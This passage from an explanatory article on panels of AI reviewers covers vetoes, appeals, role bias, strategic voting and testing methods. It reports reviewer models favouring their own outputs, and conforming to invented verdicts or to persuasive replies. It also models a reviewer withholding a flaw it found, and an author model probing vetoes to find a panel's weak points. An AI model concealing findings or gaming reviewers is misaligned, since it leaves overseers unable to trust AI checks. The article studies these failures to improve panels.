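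| Method | Majorities rightly overturned | Majorities wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

When the classifier overturned the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4o. He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shared with the three models. That is plausible, but the classifier also had an advantage because the researchers tuned its threshold to avoid wrong reversals. GPT-4o had no such threshold and overturned more than three times as many majorities. A fairer test would let GPT-4o overturn a majority only when its confidence passed a similarly tuned threshold.

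The classifier's reported gain is probably a little too high as well, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six question sets using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. The best single threshold for all six sets gave a gain of 1.1 points. The classifier also wasn't fully independent of language models, since GPT-4o supplied eight of its features. Without those eight, it still gained 1.4 points, with 32 correct reversals and 7 incorrect ones.

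The gain also depended on the subject. On school maths problems, all 11 reversals were right and accuracy rose by 8 points. On pronoun puzzles, the classifier made only one reversal. This suggests that reversals work best when a dissenter can point to a specific mistake, as a code reviewer often can.

The calculation for a review panel would change if one kind of error did more harm than the other. Suppose an arbiter could only turn approvals into rejections, and made 70 correct reversals for every 94 wrong ones. It would still be worth using if a false approval did more than 94 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, times as much harm as a false rejection. An arbiter that turns rejections into approvals would have to be much more reliable.

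### Limiting a veto and hearing appeals

A developer can limit a veto by requiring evidence for it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a similar limit on a single reviewer that checked another model's choice among seven options. The choice had to satisfy a fixed rule, such as staying within a budget, and then do as much good as possible. With free override, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the original choice. With the evidence requirement, the recommendation replaced the original only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original broke the fixed rule and the recommendation did not.

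This table shows what free override did to choices that already satisfied the fixed rule:

| Task | Reviewer | Best choices it spoiled | Other choices it changed to the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Qwen3 8B | 88.5% | 2.1% |
| Public policy | Mistral Small 24B | 88.5% | 6.3% |
| Public projects | Qwen3 8B | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| Public projects | Mistral Small 24B | 40.6% | 87.5% |

The evidence rule prevented all of these changes, good and bad, while keeping nearly all the successful repairs of choices that broke the fixed rule. Whether it is better than free override depends on how often the author model is already right. With Qwen as reviewer, the evidence rule did better on the public projects if more than 46% of the rule-abiding choices were already the best ones. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%. Both reviewers were small models. Free override is more dangerous than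 a veto because it can replace good work with bad, but a reviewer that can veto without evidence can block good work just as freely.

Giving the reviewer more options was not a reliable safeguard. When Ali let the reviewers keep, replace or escalate a choice, Qwen kept all 48 correct choices but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the fixed rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices, and neither model ever escalated.

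It may therefore be better for the program to decide when to escalate. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a rule for this. The program rejects a change if a veto-holder or enough other reviewers reject it. If the change is not rejected and enough reviewers approve it, the program approves it. Otherwise, the program escalates the decision.

A veto is still final under that rule, so a developer may want to add an appeal. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that if human committees could veto military uses of AI research, those vetoes should be open to appeal. They would also limit vetoes to grounds set in advance and have the committee decide collectively, partly because hostile actors might gain control of the veto.

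In the five-reviewer example, a program could send a veto to appeal whenever at least three of the other four reviewers approve the output. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are bad. If A, the veto-holder, is no better than the others, about 91 vetoes would go to appeal, 85 of them on sound outputs. With the stronger A, about 17 would, roughly half of them on sound outputs. Appeals are most useful, then, when the veto-holder is mediocre.

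The appeal should go to a person or a new test, because the other reviewers have already voted and A has already rejected the output. If that person or test approves 95% of sound outputs and 10% of bad ones, the appeal raises the share of sound outputs passed by the panel with the ordinary A from 89.7% to 98.7%. False approvals rise only from 10.4% to 11.0%.

The developer can also use the results of appeals to decide whether A should keep its veto. If most of A's vetoes are overturned on appeal, the developer can limit the veto to certain kinds of flaw or give A an ordinary vote instead. Appeals don't cover the bad outputs that A approves, so the developer should also plant known flaws in some outputs and count how many A misses.

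## When reviewers have different aims

An appeal can settle whether a veto was right only if everyone agrees on what the panel is for. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about an output and still vote differently, because they want different things from the verdict. Their aims can differ in four ways:

- Roles: the developer tells one reviewer to be strict and another to be lenient.
- Error costs: one reviewer worries more about approving bad work, and another about blocking sound work.
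- Values: the reviewers disagree about how much safety, honesty or personal freedom should count.
- A stake in the result: a reviewer favours its own outputs, its developer's, or those of a party it represents.

More evidence can correct a reviewer that is mistaken. It does much less for reviewers that disagree about what a good output is.

### Strict and lenient roles

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges*, found that a strict reviewer and a lenient one do not settle on a middle score, although developers often assign opposing roles in the hope that they will. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5 27B, scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. In the main set-up, one copy of a model was told to assume that the text was flawed, and another copy was told to give credit for its strengths.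 They scored separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds. The panel's score was the average of their two final scores.

The error below is the typical distance from the human score, and the rank correlation measures how well the reviewers put the texts in order:

| Set-up | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Rank correlation, essays | Rank correlation, summaries |
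|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral reviewer | 0.644 | 0.682 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| One strict reviewer | 0.973 | 0.884 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| One lenient reviewer | 0.582 | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral reviewers, after discussion | 0.733 | 0.687 | 0.451 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient, after discussion | 0.935 | 0.813 | 0.424 | 0.409 |

Song and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the roles. They are right about the size of the errors, because removing the roles but keeping the discussion eliminates about 70% of the added error on essays and nearly all of it on summaries. Their explanation is less clearly right for the ranking of essays, because about two-thirds of that loss also appears when two neutral reviewers discuss the essays.

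When a strict reviewer was paired with a lenient one, their final scores were closer to the strict reviewer's. The pairs settled at 2.90 for essays and 3.83 for summaries, below the midpoints of 3.15 and 3.95 between the scores the two roles gave alone. This may be because a reviewer can't point to the absence of a flaw the way it can point to a flaw. The errors grew when reviewers saw each other's reasons but not their scores, so the reviewers were not just anchoring on each other's numbers.

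A strict reviewer that works alone scores every text lower than a neutral reviewer does, but ranks the texts almost as well. A developer can compensate by lowering the pass mark, so the strict reviewer does less damage than its error suggests. Changing the pass mark can't correct a ranking that discussion among reviewers has made less accurate.

Giving one model several roles doesn't make it several independent reviewers. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), one model played all three roles on a panel that checked whether evidence supported a claim. The roles' errors were still strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert. The panel was reliably better than a single reviewer on two of six datasets and reliably worse on one, though the single reviewer was a different variant of the model.

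### Reviewers that favour their own work

Current models still favor their own outputs without being told to, though the extent varies by task. This self-preference averaged 1.22 places out of eight in the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, while *CAREBench* found no strong pattern of it.

Self-preference may arise because a model's answers fit its own idea of a good answer, rather than because it wants its side to win. Reviewers also favour other models that make errors similar to their own. A reviewer that wanted its side to win should favour that side's work more when it knows who wrote what, but in the medical test, reviewers favoured it slightly less. Telling reviewers to be fair to competitors may therefore not help much, because the bias doesn't depend on knowing who the competitors are.

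The effect on a panel depends on how many related reviewers it has. In the running example, each of five reviewers approves 30% of bad outputs. Suppose a reviewer from the author model's family approves 60% of that model's bad outputs:

| Panel | Bad outputs approved |
|---|---|
| Majority of five, no favouritism | 16.3% |
| Majority of five, one related reviewer | 24.2% |
| Majority of five, two related reviewers | 34.5% |
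| Related reviewer removed, three of four must approve | 8.4% |

Removing the related reviewer works well here partly because requiring three approvals from four reviewers is stricter than requiring three from five. The panel then approves 94.8% of sound outputs instead of 99.1%. A developer comparing several companies' models would have to change the panel for each author model, which may make the scores harder to compare.

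### When a reviewer should ignore its own evidence

Economists and political scientists have studied committees whose members care about the outcome. Their main result is that a member may do better by voting against their own evidence, even if everyone has the same goal. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed this for juries that must be unanimous to convict. As in Bouton and colleagues' example, one juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. In a jury of twelve, those other votes suggest that eleven people saw signs of guilt, which may outweigh the juror's own doubts.

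A panel that must be unanimous to approve has the same structure, with approval in place of conviction. Suppose each of the five reviewers finds favourable evidence in 90% of sound outputs and 30% of bad ones, and the two kinds of output are equally common. A reviewer that finds unfavourable evidence should put the odds that the output is sound at 1 to 7. But its rejection matters only if the other four approve. If they vote honestly, each approval triples the odds, raising them to 81 to 7, a probability of about 92%, so the reviewer should approve.

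If all the reviewers reasoned this way and always approved, their approvals would carry no information and the argument would collapse. The stable outcome is in between. Let *s* and *b* be the chances of favourable evidence for a sound and a bad output, *n* the number of reviewers, and σ the chance that a reviewer approves despite unfavourable evidence. As before, κ combines how common bad outputs are with how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. A reviewer with unfavourable evidence is indifferent between its two votes when

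$$(1-s)\big[s + (1-s)\sigma\big]^{n-1} = \kappa\,(1-b)\big[b + (1-b)\sigma\big]^{n-1}$$

The left side is the harm from rejecting sound outputs when the vote decides, and the right side is the harm from approving bad ones. With κ = 1 and five reviewers, σ is about 0.40. Solving for other panel sizes gives:

| Reviewers, all must approve | Bad approved, honest votes | Bad approved, strategic votes | Sound approved, honest votes | Sound approved, strategic votes |
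|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 73.3% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 8.4% | 34.9% | 72.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 10.3% | 0% | 72.3% |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's most surprising result is that, under a unanimity rule, adding reviewers makes false approvals more common if the reviewers vote strategically. If they vote honestly, adding reviewers makes the rule stricter. With five reviewers, strategic voting approves about 26 times as many bad outputs as honest voting does. It still makes fewer errors overall when false approvals and false rejections count equally, because honest unanimity rejects so much sound work. Requiring approval from four of five honest reviewers reduces both kinds of error compared with strategic unanimity, approving 3.1% of bad outputs and 91.9% of sound ones.

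A developer can remove the reason for strategic voting by setting the approval threshold according to how bad each kind of error is, as long as the reviewers share the developer's view of this. In this example, a reviewer under unanimity has a reason to approve despite unfavourable evidence only if κ is below 11.6, and unanimity is too strict a rule for those values. If the panel requires four approvals, honest voting is stable for any κ between 0.55 and 11.6, which is also the range in which that rule is best.

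Suppose four reviewers vote honestly under the four-approval rule, but the fifth acts as if κ were 20. Its vote changes the result only when exactly three others approve. In that case, even if its own evidence is favourable, the odds that the output is sound are only 11.6 to 1, below the 20 to 1 it requires, so it rejects everything. Approval then requires all four other reviewers to approve, and the panel approves just 65.6% of sound outputs. If the fifth reviewer instead acted as if κ were 0.3, it would approve everything, and the panel would approve 8.4% of bad outputs instead of 3.1%.

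### What talking changes

The jury model leaves out discussion before the vote and the mistrial that follows when a real jury can't agree. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, found general conditions under which, with both added, jurors vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

With mistrials, a lone vote to acquit leads to another trial instead of an acquittal, so a doubtful juror risks less by voting honestly. A review panel could do the same by requiring a unanimous vote to either approve or reject an output, and referring every other case to a person. In the running example, if that person is always right, honest voting is stable when a referral is at least about 0.5% as bad as a wrong verdict. But the panel would refer 41% of sound outputs and 83% of bad ones, so this mainly suits a small number of important decisions.

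AI juries may fail to agree even more often. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), models played the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, and a hung jury was the most common outcome. The juror who wins over the others in the film held out as expected, but the others didn't change their votes. Only Llama 4 Scout produced a verdict. Shu's code reviewers, by contrast, were almost always unanimous after one round. The assigned characters may explain some of the difference, since changing one's vote can mean stepping out of character.

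Discussion helps a panel that requires unanimous approval. If the five reviewers first tell each other honestly what they found, they can all approve whenever at least four findings are favourable. The panel then gets the same results as it would under the better rule, which requires only four approvals.

Gerardi and Yariv (2007) proved in *Deliberative voting* that once jurors can talk freely, every voting rule allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes, except the two that require unanimity to convict or to acquit. Jurors can use the discussion to settle on a verdict and then all vote for it. No single juror can then change the result by voting differently, unless the rule requires unanimity for that verdict.

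The threshold may still matter once reviewers talk, because the theorem is only about which outcomes are possible, and panels with different rules may settle on different ones. The theorem also covers cases where a juror votes for a verdict it dislikes because its vote wouldn't change the result. Talking also helps only if the reviewers are honest with each other.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed in 2006 that requiring a unanimous vote can discourage honest discussion. Under that rule, members will share everything they know only if it is common knowledge that they all want the same thing. Their earlier working paper, *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, contrasts this with the optimistic view that rational discussion would make voting unnecessary.

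In the running example, suppose approval must be unanimous, four reviewers have a κ of 1, and the fifth has a κ of 20 and so approves only if all five findings are favourable. One of the four finds a flaw. Its report changes the verdict only if the other four findings are favourable, and in that case by its own standard the panel should still approve, because the odds are 11.6 to 1 in the output's favour. Reporting the flaw would lead the strict reviewer to block the output, so the reviewer that found it does better by withholding it.

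Under majority rule, with four approvals needed, the strict reviewer can't block approval alone, so the others have no need to hide flaws from it. But the strict reviewer then has a reason to exaggerate flaws. If three of the others report favourable findings, its own favourable report would tip the panel towards an approval it doesn't want.

### Do AI reviewers vote strategically?

People do vote against their own information, at least some of the time. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), volunteers in groups of three or six did a task like a jury's. When the verdict had to be unanimous, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory of strategic voting explained individual votes well but was worse at predicting the groups' verdicts.

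There is much less evidence on AI reviewers. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model is given its own preferences, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to determine whether a dishonest one would have helped and whether the model found it. The design calls for 9,600 responses from four models, but the paper reports only baselines from the program. Manipulating an election when all the other votes are visible is also easier than inferring what those votes would be if the model's own were decisive.

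Models do vote for their own interests when told to. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had Qwen3-Next 80B play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. In the final experiment, when an offer would have lost points for one group, that group's representative vetoed it in all 83 cases, and all 37 offers that helped everyone passed. But this isn't strategic voting in the sense above, because an honest vote and a strategic one are the same in a single yes-or-no vote with known payoffs.

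There is some reason to expect little strategic voting from ordinary review panels. When Shu's reviewers saw made-up verdicts, most of those that changed their own verdicts moved towards the apparent majority, which looks like simple conformity. A strategic reviewer would also need to know the voting rule and have some idea of how the others will vote. A developer can leave this information out of the prompt and collect each reviewer's findings before any discussion.

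An easy way to test this directly would be to have the same reviewers judge the same outputs twice, in separate sessions, telling them once that a majority decides and once that approval must be unanimous. The jury model predicts more approvals under unanimity, especially of doubtful outputs. If the reviewers instead took "unanimous" as a hint to be careful, they would approve fewer. Either change would make error rates measured under one rule a poor guide to error rates under the other.

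### When there is no right answer

Some outputs have no ground truth. Reviewers of a reply about a family quarrel or a housing policy may disagree because they have different values, and a panel that reports agreement may hide useful information about those differences.

Sela (2026) tested this in *Preserving Disagreement* with a system called the AI Council. Three models argued for three policy options, and seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator represented a value, such as security, simplicity or performance. Mistral 7B played every part in one version, while the other used seven different models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the evaluators.

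Sela measured how far the evaluators' first choices were concentrated on one option, on a scale where 0% is an even split and 100% is full agreement:

| Scenario | One model | Seven models | First choices for the leading option, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | From about 5.6 to 4.5 |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | From about 4.5 to 3.4 |

In the child-welfare scenario, the option that offered families the most resources still won 32 of 35 runs with the mixed panel. In the housing scenario, switching from a single model to the mixed panel also changed which option won most often. The single model chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs, while the mixed panel chose rent control in 15 of 35, public housing in 12 and deregulation in three, with five ties.

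The extra disagreement may have causes other than the assigned values. Three of the seven evaluators had the same value, security, but behaved differently because they ran on different models. Sela also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate whether each evaluator's reasoning followed from its value. Where two evaluators' values should conflict, both reasoned from their values in only 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing. A mixed panel therefore gives a wider range of opinions, but a developer can't assume that each opinion reflects the evaluator's assigned value.

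Giving more weight to the evaluators with better reasoning didn't reliably reduce concentration either. Concentration fell from 46.1% to 40.8% on child welfare but rose from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing, because the two most faithful evaluators on housing usually preferred the same option.

If reviewers with different values talk, the most stubborn one may decide the result. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. In each pair, both models gave a verdict at the same time, then read each other's reasons and could revise for up to three more rounds:

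| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed their first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person who posted the dispute in about 80% of cases, compared with just over half for the other two models. It also appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, so when a pair that included it disagreed at first and agreed later, the other model had usually adopted GPT-4.1's verdict, and often its values.

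Taking turns reversed this. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of disputes. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed immediately in only 40%, a lower rate than when neither could see the other's answer. So the speaking order can decide whose values prevail. Telling the models to value consensus as much as correctness made them revise more, but they didn't agree more often.

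All these models are now old, and a newer one may hold to its verdict in different cases. But the problem doesn't depend on the models' ability, because when there is no right answer, no one can show that the model that gave way was wrong. For such outputs, it seems better to keep the separate verdicts and report the disagreement.

### Parties with opposed interests

Reviewers may also represent organisations that want different outcomes. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, O'Hare (2026) tried several voting rules in a simulation where three parties share one screening rule and propose changes to it. Each party's vote depended on its own private records, so the simulation tests the voting rules, not how language models behave.

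Under majority rule, two parties passed a change that harmed the third, because the change didn't affect either of them. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each passed its own version in turn, so the shared rule kept switching between the two versions.

Requiring unanimity prevented the first kind of harm but caused others. When some records contained errors, a mistaken party vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 random cases. Unanimity also didn't always protect the parties. In one conflict, the only change all three would accept was in an area that one party's records didn't cover, and it broke as many cases as it fixed.

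Vetoes also leaked information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated that party's private limit at 37, when the true value was 38. An author model that can resubmit its work and see each vote could probably find a review panel's weak points in the same way. A developer can limit the number of attempts, but an honest author still needs the reviewer to explain a rejection in order to fix the problem.

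O'Hare resolved the conflicts by letting a veto stand only if a test laboratory confirmed it with new measurements. The simulation assumed that the laboratory was always right, so this method was guaranteed to succeed. In the final design, O'Hare replaced voting with a neutral body that checked each change.

Ali's games show the same contrast between rules with language models casting the votes. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played twice under each rule, three copies of GPT-4.1 voted on plans:

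| Rule | Plans passed, out of 24 | Plans that cost one group points |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 | 15 |
| Unanimity | 2 | 0 |

Unanimity protected every group but usually left them all with the fallback, although each game had a plan that would have made everyone better off. That plan reached a final vote under unanimity only twice, so the voters weren't the main obstacle.

In one of the later games with Qwen3-Next 80B, such a plan was proposed but left off the ballot. The three groups would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative, which controlled the ballot, instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. Someone who saw only the votes would blame the second group for blocking a deal, even though it had proposed one that would have left all three groups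 better off than a failed vote.

In all 60 games, the representative that stood to lose requested a plan that helped everyone, but the proposer put such a plan to the vote in only six. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, it did so in 31, about as often as if it had picked plans at random. Putting the request on the ballot would have given voters a plan that helped everyone in every game, though Ali did not run that version. The equivalent in a review panel would be to let a reviewer that rejects an output propose a specific change, and have the panel vote on the changed output before the rejection becomes final.

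## How review panels are tested

A developer tests a panel by comparing its verdicts with a ground truth. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can make a useless panel look good when most of the feedback it reviews is valid. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a panel that approved everything would have been about 92.5% accurate.

### Separate rates for the two errors

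Suppose 75 of every 1,000 outputs are bad. The table compares approving everything with the independent reviewers from the running example:

| Rule | Sound outputs approved | Bad outputs approved | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| One reviewer | 90.0% | 30.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 16.3% | 98.0% | 91.4% |
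| Four approvals out of five | 91.9% | 3.1% | 92.2% | 94.4% |

When bad outputs are rare, approving everything can score higher on plain accuracy than a reviewer that catches 70% of them, and even slightly higher than a panel that catches 97%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of sound outputs approved and the share of bad outputs rejected. But it treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, which they rarely are, so a test should report both error rates and let the developer decide how much weight to give each.

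Measuring the false approval rate precisely takes a lot of bad outputs. With 75 of them, a measured rate of 16.3% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A developer can add more bad outputs to the test, but that inflates the share of approved outputs that are bad. For the majority of five, that share is 14.1% if half the test outputs are bad and 1.3% if 7.5% are. The developer should measure the two error rates on the enlarged set, then use them to calculate the share for the proportion of bad outputs found in ordinary work.

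A fair test of a review panel requires reliable ground truth. It compares the panel with the best single reviewer at the same cost, records verdicts before and after any discussion, and has the panel review some outputs again with misleading context added.

### Four kinds of ground truth

Running code gives the most objective answer, as with Ullah and Serwadda's database queries, but most outputs can't be run. Tests also check only what their writer thought of. One of the test sets in Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, concerns programs that can pass a public set of tests and still fail a hidden set.

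Planting errors works as a test for any kind of text because the experimenter knows exactly where each error is. For this reason, Clanuwat recommends planting contradictions in conference papers in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), and criticizes most tests of AI reviewers for rewarding imitation of human reviews. However, a list of planted errors shows only which of them a reviewer missed, not whether the reviewer's other objections are wrong.

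In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), panels of three models scored reviews of astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The correlation between two models' votes was 0.90 to 0.93 when they judged whether a review had caught a listed error, but 0.32 to 0.58 when they judged whether an objection to an unaltered paper was justified. A test with planted errors can therefore measure false approvals much more reliably than false rejections.

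Planted errors may also differ from the flaws that matter in practice. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but argues that finding planted ones has little in common with ordinary paper review in the life sciences.

Human labels can cover questions of judgment that no test settles, but they are expensive, and labellers make mistakes, as the proof graders in Huang and colleagues' study did.

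Past human decisions are the easiest ground truth to obtain, since conferences already have scores and decisions for thousands of papers. They are also the weakest, because a panel loses points for identifying a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, and some models' training data may include the published outcomes.

### A test with 150 planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used planted errors to test whether a reviewer from another developer adds more than a second review by the model that wrote the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. It then planted five errors in each piece, one from each of five types, such as a factual mistake or a missing function. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the work in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

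The main comparison allowed two reviews per piece of work:

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude, in separate new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews, but it led two GPT-5.4 reviews by only about 4 points, which could be chance. (That comparison omits one piece of work because a session failed.) Much of the gain may therefore have come from using GPT-5.4 at all. Without the comparison to two GPT-5.4 reviews, the result would have looked like clear proof that different models complement each other.

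In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so the pair found 85 in total. Two independent reviewers with the same success rates would have had about 24 in common and found about 96 in total. This suggests that the two models tended to miss the same errors, though probably less often than two copies of Claude do.

Which model reviewed better also depended on the type of work. On a combined measure of errors caught and false alarms avoided, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but much worse on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%).

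A test can go wrong even when the list of errors is known, as Song's scoring program shows. It gave each finding up to 3 points for its location, up to 4 for keywords it shared with the description of the error and 1 for naming the right type of error. A finding needed 2 points to count as a success, so a comment on the right line could count even if it described a different problem. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some of what Claude found. The program also counted any real defect that nobody had planted as a false alarm. Song did not check the matches by hand.

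Chance also affected the results. Claude found 56 errors in its first run, 37 in its second and 29 in its third. The main comparison used the first runs, which were among the more favourable. Across all combinations of runs, though, even the worst mixed pair found more errors than the best Claude pair. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Before the analysis, Song checked the session records and excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Developers should keep the reviewers' raw responses so that others can make the same check.

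### The same budget for both sides

Song matched the number of reviews but not their cost. GitHub, the code-hosting company, came closer to a fair comparison when it redesigned the code reviews in its Copilot assistant. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model set-up caught 61.3%.

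This is some of the best evidence for mixed panels, because the single model could use its whole budget on extra runs. A five-point gap matters when the bugs are critical. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of false alarms, and a set-up that flags more problems will usually catch more bugs. The comparison would be stronger if both sides had also raised the same number of false alarms.

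GitHub now sells three versions:

| Version | Reviewers | Issues caught | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, with a vote on each finding | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight from three models, plus one that checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches 10 points more. GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews but the other two versions on outside code as well, so the comparison between versions is probably rough. The checking reviewer may help more than extra votes, since it can open files outside the proposed change. In one example, a reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing, and the checking reviewer found another file that already handled the problem.

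### Verdicts before and after discussion

A test should save every reviewer's verdict at every stage and count how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If it records only the final verdicts, a developer can't tell whether discussion corrected errors or, as with Shu's code reviewers, mostly led all the reviewers to agree on them.

To test whether misleading context sways a panel, a developer can have it judge the same output twice, once as is and once with an addition that doesn't change the output's quality. The addition might be invented peer verdicts, as in Hu and Qu's experiment, or a reply from the author. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), a confident reply with no new evidence raised an AI reviewer's scores for 81% of papers and lowered none. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a model polish a paper by rewriting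 it could also significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

The developer should count changed verdicts separately for sound and bad outputs. A reply has worked as intended if it persuades the panel to approve sound work it had wrongly rejected, but a reply that gets bad work approved has exposed a weakness in the panel.

### A panel followed through every stage of peer review

Most studies test one stage of a panel's work. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) followed AI reviewers through a conference's whole review process: separate reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion, and the decision by an area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews. The study used 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The conferences' records of what human reviewers did at each stage served as the ground truth. The panel had up to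 eight models, each from a different family, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi.

Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 performed best. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

Eight competent models can be worth less as a panel than three people if the models' errors are more correlated. For a rough estimate, suppose each model is as accurate as each person, and the correlation between errors is 0.35 for models and 0.1 for people. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the eight models are then worth 2.3 independent reviewers, and the three people are worth 2.5.

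The panel's eight reviews combined also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This may not be a serious failing, because people also miss much of what other people notice. According to earlier work that *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes, the points raised by GPT-4 and a human reviewer overlapped about as much as those of two human reviewers. The measure also leaves out problems that only the models found. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a program determined which weaknesses the panel had missed, with human annotations as a check.

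The later stages did not correct the shared errors. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. This matches Shu's results with code.

The chairs did not correct the panel either. Wei and colleagues had nine models act as area chairs and counted how often all nine disagreed with the conference's decision. Newsroom America reports that this happened on 11.2% of submissions when the chairs read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on them. Still, when all eight reviews of a paper omit the same point, a chair has little information with which to correct the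 omission.

*ReviewerToo* (2025), an earlier study of AI in peer review, presented the last stage more favorably. It described combining the reviews in a final step as crucial, but cautioned that AI reviewers may do worse after reading a rebuttal.

Wei and colleagues then tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. This standard is demanding, since a remedy could achieve one of the two and still fail, but it is the right one for a panel whose scores are used to make decisions, because reviewers can easily become more independent by becoming more erratic.

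The study's main weakness is that it treats the human reviewers' judgments as correct. When several models disagree with the reviewers in the same way, the study counts this as a shared error, though the models may sometimes be right. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models judge papers similarly, but weaker evidence of how often they are wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, and advise against letting a panel score papers without a person involved.

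### When one AI review beats an expert's

Six weeks earlier, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review draft papers before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of theirs high or very high.

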